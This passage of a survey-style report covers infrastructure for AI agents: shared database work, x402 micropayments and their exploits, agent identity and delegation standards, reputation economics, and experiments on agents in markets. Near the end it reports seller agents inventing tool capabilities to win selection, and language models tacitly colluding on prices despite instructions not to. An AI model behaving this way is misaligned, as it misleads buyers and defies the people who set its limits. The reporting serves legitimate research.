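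The database would consider the waiting probes together. It would run shared steps once, give approximate answers where the brief allows them and skip queries that are unlikely to add anything. If it approximates too much, though, the agent will send follow-up questions and the total work may increase. Choosing a suitable level of accuracy from a vague brief is an open problem.

A memory store would keep what earlier agents had learned, such as which tables hold sales data, so later agents wouldn't have to find out again. These notes can go out of date when someone adds a table. Sharing them can also leak information between users whose agents ask similar questions. The database would store the branches' common data once and record only the differences, since thousands of branches might be 90% identical.

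The replies would change too. Suppose an agent searches for sales in "CA", but the table spells out "California". An ordinary database returns an empty result, and the agent has to guess why. The proposed system would explain the mismatch. It could also estimate the computing resources a large query would need before running it and suggest a narrower one, or point out that it has just answered a similar question.

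Giurgiu and Nidd (2025), in *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads*, give an example that shows where this guidance would help. A logistics company has an agent that looks for unusual delivery delays. The agent knows roughly what the database contains but not the names of the tables, so it goes through three steps:

```
1. Look for table names containing "delivery" or "delay"
2. SELECT act_delivery, eta FROM shipments LIMIT 5;
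3. SELECT region, AVG(act_delivery - eta)
   FROM shipments GROUP BY region;
```

In the first step, the agent finds a table called "shipments". The second step fetches five rows, and the agent infers from them that two columns hold the actual and expected delivery times. It guesses that the difference between them is the delay and tests this with a third query, which averages the delay in each region. If the averages show nothing unusual, the agent tries another table. With the design by Liu and colleagues, the database's first reply could include an explanation of the two columns, making the second query unnecessary.

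Giurgiu and Nidd add a shared cache that stores results by the query's meaning instead of its exact text. If another agent later asked which regions have late parcels, the cache could return the averages from the third query. Matching by meaning can return the wrong result, since "late parcels by region" and "lost parcels by region" look alike but need different answers. Giurgiu and Nidd also warn that hundreds of agents exploring at once can delay each other when they consult the database's internal list of tables, which ordinary software rarely uses so heavily.

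Both papers are proposals, and nobody yet seems to have built and measured a complete system of this kind, though work from 2026 covers parts of it. *BranchBench* (2026) tested existing databases on five kinds of agent work that involve branching, including software development and data cleaning. Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, which makes branches slower to create but faster to use than in Dolt, where all branches share one running system. The databases tested also lacked built-in support for comparing results across branches, which an agent must do to choose the best one. *Efficient LLM Serving for Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the idea of sharing repeated work to calls to AI models, which often overlap as queries do.

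Sharing work makes each query cheaper to answer, but it gives an operator no reason to send fewer of them. A price does.

### Why people didn't pay by the page

The designers of HTTP, the rules browsers and servers follow to exchange web pages, thought people might pay for pages as they read. They reserved a reply code for this, 402 ("Payment Required"), but it went almost unused for decades.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI and blockchain technology might combine, blames the failure of very small online payments on the effort of deciding whether to make them. If an article costs two cents and a reader who values an hour at $20 spends ten seconds deciding whether to buy it, those ten seconds are worth more than five cents. Online shops avoided the problem because one decision covers a whole basket, and most websites turned to advertising.

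Lohe and colleagues instead emphasise that collecting a very small payment used to cost more than the payment itself. Both obstacles probably mattered. Allen and colleagues point out that people still didn't take up micropayments after cryptocurrencies lowered the cost of payment. This supports their explanation, although early cryptocurrencies also had unstable prices and were awkward to use.

An agent can follow a spending policy, so its principal doesn't have to judge each purchase. The woman with the fridge might allow up to one cent a page and 50 cents a task. The policy works best as a simple rule in the agent's software, because using a model to judge each offer also costs money. At $5 per million tokens, reading a 1,000-token offer costs half a cent, five times the price of a tenth-of-a-cent data request.

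### One payment through x402

In May 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that puts the old reply code to use. Suppose the woman's agent wants a laboratory's fridge-filter test results, which cost one cent.

1. The agent requests the page in the ordinary way.
2. The laboratory's server replies with code 402, the price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software checks the price against the spending policy and signs an authorisation to move one cent to that address. The authorisation has an expiry time and a number that works only once. No money has moved yet.
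4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the wallet's balance.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain and pays the network's fee. The stablecoin's smart contract moves the cent to the laboratory.
7. The server returns the test results with a receipt.

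For the agent, Polygon notes, all this takes only two requests and two replies. It needs no account with the laboratory.

The server may send the results before the money arrives, since checking a payment is faster than settling it. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how buyers can exploit this. The buyer's signature covers the payee, amount, expiry time and single-use number, but not the page being bought, so a buyer can sign a payment for one report and attach it to a request for another at the same price. A buyer can also send one authorisation with many requests at once, and a carelessly written server may answer several of them even though the blockchain will accept the payment only once. These attacks worked against official developer kits, and the researchers have proposed fixes.

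Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, launched in July 2025, also uses code 402. A site owner can let each crawler in free, charge it a site-wide price or block it. Pay-per-crawl was still in private beta in August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*. Cloudflare's newer Monetization Gateway is meant to charge any caller for any resource. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names the search company Ceramic.ai and the investor network Stocktwits among the first sellers.

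Prices like these could partly replace slowness as a limit on requests. If each of Prince's 5,000 sites charged a tenth of a cent, an agent's research for one purchase would cost $5. That's a lot for a $32 filter, so the principal would have a reason to settle for 50 sites and pay five cents. The shop itself would probably keep its product pages free, because a visit may lead to a sale. A site that only publishes reviews has nothing to sell, so it would have more reason to charge.

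### How much agents actually pay

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, by the third quarter of 2026. The count was about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. The payment counts are running totals, so they can't show a decline in use. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* reports that the monthly count across all of x402 peaked in late 2025 and had fallen by May 2026.

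Most of the payments may not involve independent buyers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced who funded the wallets behind 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of the payments, money went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a closed group. Another 64% passed between wallets with linked funding or matching address patterns. One funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98% of that money went back to the funder.

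Inflating the count is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost them about $356,000. Some of the linked wallets may be legitimate, since a company that provides wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account. The researchers could therefore only estimate that genuine, independent trade was between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that outside payers sent to services in a public catalogue, and the upper figure is the amount the researchers couldn't show to be fictitious. The catalogue contained 25,163 offers on Base but only 811 distinct recipients, and 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

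Even a genuine payment may come from an ordinary script. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the analytics firm TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Hodge estimated that agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of this, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Both estimates count only buyers whose payments vary in size, so they miss any agent that keeps buying the same service at the same price. Hodge also estimated that agents spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

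So x402 works, but agents seem to buy very little through it. They may well spend much more in ways these studies don't measure, such as through their operators' ordinary accounts with data providers.

### Whether small payments need a blockchain

Blockchain payments compete mainly with ordinary accounts. Allen and colleagues, many of whom belong to a cryptocurrency research group, conclude that the industry has shown that agents can pay by blockchain but still has to show, with numbers, that this is better than a centralised alternative.

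Sellers can take card payments for very small charges by adding them up first. A thousand requests at a tenth of a cent each make one card payment of $1, and cloud companies have billed registered customers by the request for years. This avoids the problem usually cited in favor of blockchain payments, that the fee for a card payment can exceed the price of a ten-cent service. Code 402 doesn't require a blockchain either. The rival Machine Payments Protocol, built by Stripe and the payments company Tempo, works with any payment network, according to its *Protocol overview*. It is small so far. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports about $25,000 in payments in the first few weeks after its launch in March 2026.

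Blockchain payment looks most useful when an agent makes a one-time purchase from a seller its operator has never dealt with, because neither side has to open an account. Even then, the parties depend on central companies. Three facilitators handled 71% of x402 transactions in mid-May 2026, and the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze the coins. Buyers also lose the right to reverse a payment, which they would have with a card. That hardly matters if the laboratory's one-cent page is blank, but it would matter if a $32 filter never arrived.

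## How can a system tell which agent it is dealing with, and for whom it acts?

A laboratory that sells a test report for one cent doesn't need to know who is buying, because it already has the money. A shop that takes a card payment and ships a $32 filter takes more risk, because the woman could later tell her card company that she never asked for the filter, and the shop would have to show that the agent was acting for her.

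### What stops working

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles or checks on mouse movements, to keep programs out. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, warned that AI might learn to pass them, and pointed out that a CAPTCHA detects programs without identifying them. A CAPTCHA is therefore little help to a shop that wants to admit the woman's agent but exclude a price scraper, because it either blocks both or, if it fails, admits both.

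Two common login standards, OAuth 2.0 and SAML, don't fit an agent that works overnight and hands parts of the job to other agents. OAuth is the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards, it assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only one step, to a single program. SAML assumes a session in a browser. Developers who use OAuth for agents without changing it either let the agent reuse the person's own login token or give it a long-lived key with broad access. If the agent reuses the token, the shop can't tell from its records which actions were the agent's and which were the woman's.

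Accounts let a shop tell customers apart, but not the agents of a single customer. If the woman runs three agents through her account and one starts sending hundreds of faulty orders, the shop may have to block her and all three agents. An operator can also switch to a new account whenever the shop blocks the old one. Creating many identities to gain influence or escape penalties is called a Sybil attack.

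### What counts as the same agent

A person who changes her name is still the same person, but an operator can keep an agent's name and change everything else about it, or run fifty copies that start with the same memories and then diverge.

Chan and colleagues deal with this by giving an ID to each instance, which is roughly one conversation between a user and an AI system. The ID has one part for the system and one for the instance.

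| What happens | Effect on the ID |
|---|---|
| A user starts a new conversation | New instance number |
| A user reloads a saved conversation | Same ID, because its history is still relevant |
| A conversation splits into two branches | Two new IDs, each linked to the original |
| A user combines several running instances | New ID, linked to those of the parts |
| The underlying model changes, or a user trains it further | New system number |

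*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly gives a separate ID to each copy of an agent and to each run of a short-lived agent, even one that lasts only seconds.

What counts as the same agent depends on why someone is asking. A buyer who liked an agent's work last week cares whether it still uses the same model. A shop with a complaint cares whether the same company still runs it, and a card company cares whether it is the agent the customer approved. It therefore helps to separate four questions: which software this is, who operates it, who its principal is, and what the principal has authorised it to do.

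### Which software it is

Chan and colleagues propose that the company running an agent create an ID for each instance and attach information to it, such as a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. The agent sends the ID with each request to a service, such as an online shop. If the agent malfunctions, the shop reports the ID to the company, which can stop that instance without affecting its other customers.

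The links between IDs matter when agents create more agents. In one example, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates sub-agents through several different AI companies. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID. Police can then follow the links back to the original agent, and then to the user.

An ID is useful only if others can check it. The company that issues the ID can sign it so that nobody else can forge one in its name, but an attacker might attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent that, the ID must be tied to each message the agent sends. Even a genuine ID may carry outdated information. Chan and colleagues noted, for example, that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published description. A user can also avoid the links between instances by copying an old conversation into a new instance by hand, and someone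 who runs an agent on their own computer has no company to issue an ID.

### Who operates it

Internet addresses are harder to fake than the names that programs announce, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses digital signatures instead. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft, which works like this:

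1. The operator creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent adds that address to each request, along with an expiry time and a signature. The signature covers at least the address, the times and the name of the site it is visiting.
3. The site fetches the public key from the address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own policy for that address, such as allowing, limiting or blocking the request.

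A valid signature proves that the message's signer holds a key published at that address. If the address belongs to a company the shop knows, the shop can reasonably infer who is responsible for the agent. Otherwise, the shop can only recognise the same party on later visits. According to the draft, a signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, so it doesn't try to stop an operator from abandoning one address and setting up another.

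Signatures can also be replayed. A signature that covers only the site's name is valid for any page on that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Someone who intercepts a signed request for a product page could attach the signature to an order. An agent can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the exact page and a fingerprint of the content. Signing these parts is optional, so a shop that accepts orders should ask for it.

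Adoption of signed requests is at an early stage. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some requests from some of its agents. For now, Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and the names agents announce.

### For whom it acts

If Meta signed all of Muse's requests with one key, the shop could tell that they came from Meta's service, but not which user each request was for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to also identify whom the agent is acting for. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another.

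1. The woman logs in to an OpenID provider, a company that vouches for people's identities. The provider issues a signed ID token with information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does this in the background. The agent gets a token of its own, which contains an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token. It contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, a list of what the agent may do, an expiry time and an address where services can check whether she has withdrawn it.
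4. The agent presents the tokens to the shop, which checks the signatures, the fingerprints, the expiry time and whether the request is within the agent's authority.

The fingerprints stop an attacker from combining the woman's delegation with a different agent. She doesn't need to know any cryptography, since her phone could hold the key and require her thumbprint before signing.

South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, signed statements that the holder can show to anyone without going through one central provider. These can let the woman reveal only the facts a shop needs. OpenID Connect, however, already has well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens, while verifiable credentials would need more work to do this on a large scale.

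### What it may buy

For payments, the closest thing to a common format is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed and gave to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets login standards. AP2 uses two kinds of signed mandate. A checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the amount and method of payment. Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that an open mandate records the user's constraints before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed one authorises a specific transaction.

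If the woman is present, she sees and approves the final basket herself. If she will be asleep, she first signs open mandates that include her agent's public key, according to a summary by the payments company Eco. When the agent has found a filter, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents both sets. The shop and the payment companies check that her signature is valid, that the agent's key is the one she named, and that the purchase meets every constraint. The payment processor then returns a signed receipt.

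Suppose her open mandate allows one filter for up to $40. A closed mandate for $45 fails the check, so the payment shouldn't go through. If the agent buys a $38 filter that doesn't fit, both mandates may be valid, but everyone can see what she asked for. This helps more when the mandate states her wishes precisely. American Express plans to protect customers against some agents' errors but warns that claims may fail if the customer asked for something like the "best" item, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

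### From a person to an agent to a sub-agent

Now suppose the woman's agent splits the job between two sub-agents. One reads reviews and buys test reports, and the other places the order.

| | Woman to agent | Agent to research sub-agent | Agent to ordering sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Research and buy one fridge filter | Read pages and buy reports | Order item 4417 from one shop |
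| Spending limit | $40 | $0.50 | $38 |
| Expires after | 24 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| May delegate further | Yes, once | No | No |

Authority shrinks in every row. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard, requires that nobody pass on more authority than they have and that the service check the whole chain. The shop would check that the woman signed the agent's credential, that the agent signed the sub-agent's, and that the sub-agent signed the order. It would also check that each credential grants no more authority than the one before. If an attacker tricks the research sub-agent with a fake review, the sub-agent can lose at most 50 cents.

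Checking each link isn't enough to enforce a budget. If the agent created three ordering sub-agents and gave each of them $38 to spend at a different shop, every chain would pass, and the woman could end up with three filters and a bill for $114. No single shop could detect this. Someone has to keep a running total, and the card issuer is well placed to do so because it sees all three payments. A similar problem arises if someone copies the sub-agent along with its secret key. The original and the copy both produce valid signatures, so the issuer should accept each payment mandate only once.

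The woman may also change her mind. If shops check with the provider before each order, she can cancel the agent's authority almost at once, but the provider then learns where her agent shops. If shops rely on expiry times, the provider learns less, but the ordering sub-agent could keep buying for up to ten minutes. Cancelling the agent's credential should also cancel both sub-agents' credentials, so the shop has to check the status of every credential in the chain, not just the last. Cancelling does not reverse a payment that has already gone through.

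Such a chain can show whether every step was within the woman's instructions, which Gong (2026) considers the key question when one automated service relies on another (*Agent-to-Agent Finance*). Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that it doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

### The state of the standards

Shops can't yet assume any of this is in place. *AI Identity* reports that companies lack a standard format for delegation chains, and that industry groups and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) see this as an obstacle to adoption.

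In February 2026, NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project concerns agents in enterprise settings, so it may be less useful to a shop that receives orders from strangers' agents.

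The IETF is still working on basic definitions. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of two of its working groups at a recent meeting in San Francisco. They discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, which existing standards haven't always made clear. The same meeting included a session on tracing delegation between agents.

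Payment companies are moving faster, but they are working on several different schemes. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group that is developing AP2, and that Mastercard has contributed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent. American Express published its own framework in October 2026, though it says it wants common standards. The framework had no live integrations at the time.

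### Why reputation weakens

When people can't verify a stranger's promises, they often rely on reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, studies what happens to reputation online when someone with a bad reputation can drop their name and come back as a newcomer.

A small model shows the problem. Let G be the gain from cheating once, C the cost of a new identity, and R the value of the reputation lost, meaning how much more the old identity would have earned than a new one. If everyone learns about the cheating, it pays when

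G > C + R

Suppose a seller's agent can take $32 for a filter and never send it. A new identity costs $1. Buyers are wary of newcomers, so a new seller earns $2 less on each of its first 20 sales, a total loss (R) of $40. Cheating and then starting again under a new identity would gain the seller $32 but cost it $41, so it stays honest. If buyers trusted newcomers as much as established sellers, R would be zero, and the seller could profit by cheating repeatedly and paying $1 for a new identity each time.

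So wariness of newcomers keeps sellers honest, but it also costs every honest newcomer $40. Friedman and Resnick proved that this kind of loss is hard to avoid. In their model, players meet at random, can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes. No stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment. Alternatively, a $35 entry fee would deter the $32 fraud even if buyers trusted newcomers fully, but it would also keep out an honest seller who expected to earn only $20.

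Agents make several of these numbers worse. Fast trading raises G. If 50 agents order before the first complaint appears, the seller gains $1,600 from the fraud, and a $40 reputation won't deter it. The penalty also shrinks if buyers can't tell who cheated them. With a 50% chance of being caught, the expected cost of cheating falls from $41 to $20.50, which is less than the gain from a single filter. Allen and colleagues note that victims may never find out which agent leaked their private data, and that by the time an agent has a bad reputation, the harm has already happened.

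Reputations are also easier to fake. Fake buyers can leave good reviews, and requiring proof of purchase may not stop them. A thousand tiny purchases between linked wallets would cost only about $2.60, based on the network fees that Ling, Zhou and colleagues estimated for payments on the Base blockchain. An operator could also earn good ratings with an expensive model, then switch to a cheap one under the same name and keep the old ratings.

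Reputation still works well for operators with a lot to lose. Meta can't easily abandon its name, so a shop learns more from a signature that links an agent to Meta than from a year of good ratings for an agent whose operator nobody knows.

### Agent Cards and public registries

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, lets agents find and work with one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of what it can do, where to reach it and where it comes from. If the woman's agent needs help checking whether a filter fits, it might find another agent whose card offers that service. But that agent's operator wrote the card, and Allen and colleagues point out that nobody else has to vouch for it. A signature would prove who made the claim, but not that the service is good.

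ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain that record agents' identities, claims about the agents and signals about their reputation. Because the records are on a blockchain, an operator can't quietly delete a bad review or backdate a registration. But an operator could still register false claims, or fill a registry with fake agents that praise each other, and the blockchain would preserve those records just as it preserves accurate ones.

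Allen and colleagues also warn that relying on reputation tends to favour established agents, and that many practical fixes involve a trusted authority, which undermines the aim of trading without one. A registry could instead require a deposit for each identity. In the model this raises C, but it has the same drawback as an entry fee if honest sellers can't afford to tie up the money.

### The privacy cost

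Tying every agent to a person would make Sybil attacks and fraud much harder, but it would also expose a great deal about people's lives. Flanagan contrasts visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. Companies that can link an agent's activities may learn the person's aims and limits as well as their actions.

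Leaving names out doesn't fully solve this. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user, and that a database linking IDs to accounts could attract hackers or governments. Advertisers could also track a long-lived agent from site to site and try to influence what it recommends.

A better approach is to share only what each service needs. The laboratory selling a one-cent report needs only a payment. The shop needs a valid payment authorisation and a delivery address, but not the woman's date of birth or details of her agent's other errands. Verifiable Intent uses this kind of selective disclosure, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. But hiding details doesn't help much if the agent shows the same public key everywhere, because companies can use the key to track it. The agent would need a different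 key or identifier for each shop.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to keep much of the benefit of lasting identities without revealing names. An issuer gives each person one free pseudonym per marketplace and never replaces it. A blind signature lets the issuer certify the pseudonym without seeing it, so the issuer can't link the pseudonym to the person. A marketplace could then ban a cheat for good without knowing who they are, or apply one limit to all the agents that act under a single pseudonym. But people could lend or sell their pseudonyms, and someone banned by mistake couldn't start again.

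Chan and colleagues recommend trying IDs first where agents can do the most damage, such as in large payments. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with lower limits. By that standard, a shop that gets a $32 order from an agent probably doesn't need to know more about the agent's principal than it would ask a human customer.

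## How do markets behave when AI agents do the buying and selling?

A shop that knows whom an agent acts for still has to win the sale. Whether the best seller wins depends on the market's rules, such as who sees which offers, in what order, and when a deal becomes final. People developed most of these rules for human traders, who need time and effort to search, have limited attention, differ in their judgement and react slowly.

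### What changes for a market when its traders do

Suppose that visiting another shop takes $2 worth of a shopper's time. Her usual shop can then charge up to $2 more than its rivals before she gains anything by looking elsewhere. If an agent can check another shop for one cent, that margin shrinks to about a cent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that cheaper search can strengthen competition. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents also make more kinds of market practical, partly because they lower the cost of finding out what people want. For example, auctions might return. eBay moved from auctions towards fixed prices partly because bidding well takes effort, but an agent can follow hundreds of auctions at once.

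So far, agents don't seem to read every listing with equal care. If they did, a place at the top of the page would be worth nothing, and sellers would have to compete on price and quality.

Differences in judgement help keep prices informative. Some buyers overrate a filter and others underrate it, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Hadfield and Koh point out that this works with agents only if each buyer is too small to move the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

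Slow reactions give people time to compare offers and to stop a mistake before it spreads. They also make price cuts worthwhile, because a shop that cuts its price attracts extra customers until its rivals respond.

### The first offer usually wins

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent could search the listings, message businesses, receive offers and pay. Each restaurant customer wanted particular dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. The researchers scored each purchase like this:

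utility = value × fit − price

A customer's utility from a purchase is its value times its fit, minus the price paid. Value is twice the average price of the dishes, and fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and flautas cost $11 on average. A suitable meal is worth $22 to the customer, so paying $10 for one gives a utility of $12. Paying $9 at a restaurant without live music gives −$9, because the fit is 0.

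When agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

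The agents' strongest bias was toward the first offer they received, which they accepted 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Even GPT-4.1, which was the most open to later offers, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3%. The order of search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally often from each of three positions in a list.

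Taking the first offer harms a customer when a later one would have been better. The businesses in the list test were identical, and if those in the offer test were too, customers lost nothing by it. Bansal and colleagues suspect that taking the first offer is one reason longer lists lowered utility, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first. The bias toward first offers also gives a restaurant more reason to reply quickly than to improve its food or cut its prices.

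No published study seems to have repeated the offer test with models from 2026, though studies of position and wording do cover newer models.

### How position and wording steer shopping agents

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop on a mock page that displayed eight products at a time, with randomised positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4 had a 4.5% chance of choosing a product in the bottom right corner and was about five times as likely to choose the same product in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 was much more likely to choose products in the left-hand column. Position still mattered when the agents read a plain list through an API, and telling them to ignore position didn't help much.

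The table shows the effect of labels and ratings on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of wording in money. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a cue such as "Only a few left in stock" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For six of the cues, the model chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% ($1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones). A claim that 10,000 customers bought a product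 is useful if true, so paying something extra for it can be reasonable, but the model had no way to check it.

Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models, such as GPT-4o, but popularity claims have continued to sway models in later tests. According to *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding a phrase like "Sold 50k+ units" cut accuracy on a shopping task by 18.5% to 24.5%, depending on the model.

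Bias towards the first listing seems to weaken as models improve. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on choices between real New York hotels, repeating each choice with the order swapped. Five small or older models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. Nearly all the others responded to price, but they differed widely in how they weighed it against quality. On the same choices, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

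The newest models tested as buyers are Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had them choose among ten real data tools by reading short descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer each question. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds and was told only to get the tool selected more often. All five models tested as sellers began to claim data that their tools mostly didn't return.

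Four of the seller models exaggerated only mildly, and buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the descriptions became so similar that buyers couldn't tell the tools apart. They took the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Their success rate on questions about Amazon products fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from random choice. Some buyers chose a database of seller contacts, which could answer none of the questions, because its description presented it as a tool for collecting product data.

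Choosing the first tool did the buyers no extra harm here, because the order was random and the descriptions gave them little other basis for choosing. But on a real platform, whoever set the order would control most of the sales.

### Agents trading for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in real goods. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then had a Claude agent with a $100 budget, which bargained for them on the company's messaging system without checking back. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already had.

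Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the deals from only one run. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

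People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on the prices it got, after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. The participants were colleagues at one AI company, trading in a market that wasn't designed to be very competitive, so the gap between the models could well be larger when strangers trade.

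In Project Swap, a later Anthropic experiment, agents traded books for 201 people (Hitzig and colleagues, 2026). The experiment helps to separate bad trading from a poor understanding of what people want. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants ended up with a score of 0.55, based on their own rankings of the books, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise information about people's preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall, so better bargaining could have closed only a small part of it.

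### How two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Tacit collusion means that competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose two shops sell the same filter, which costs each shop $20. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $32, each earns $600 a day (50 × $12). If one shop cuts its price to $31, it gets all 100 customers and earns $1,100. If the other then cuts to $21 and the first follows, each earns $50 a day.

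The profit from cutting the price first depends on how fast the other shop reacts. If a manager reviews prices once a week, the shop that cuts first gains an extra $500 a day for seven days, or $3,500. A price war costs each shop $550 a day compared with staying at $32, so it would have to last more than six days to wipe out that gain. If an agent checks the competitor's price every minute, the gain is about 35 cents, and less than a minute of price war cancels it. Two agents that work this out, or learn it by trial and error, have good reason to leave the price at $32, even if they never communicate.

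Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple learning programs in a simulated market reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. One explanation, which Hadfield and Koh attribute to Abada and Lambin, is that the programs stop experimenting too early to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. When researchers forced them to experiment more, prices moved towards the competitive level.

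There is also real-world evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. Riemer and colleagues (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that reasoning language models tacitly colluded in pricing games even when told not to, so a prompt instruction is a weak safeguard. An operator might instead bind its agent to limits that outsiders can check cryptographically.

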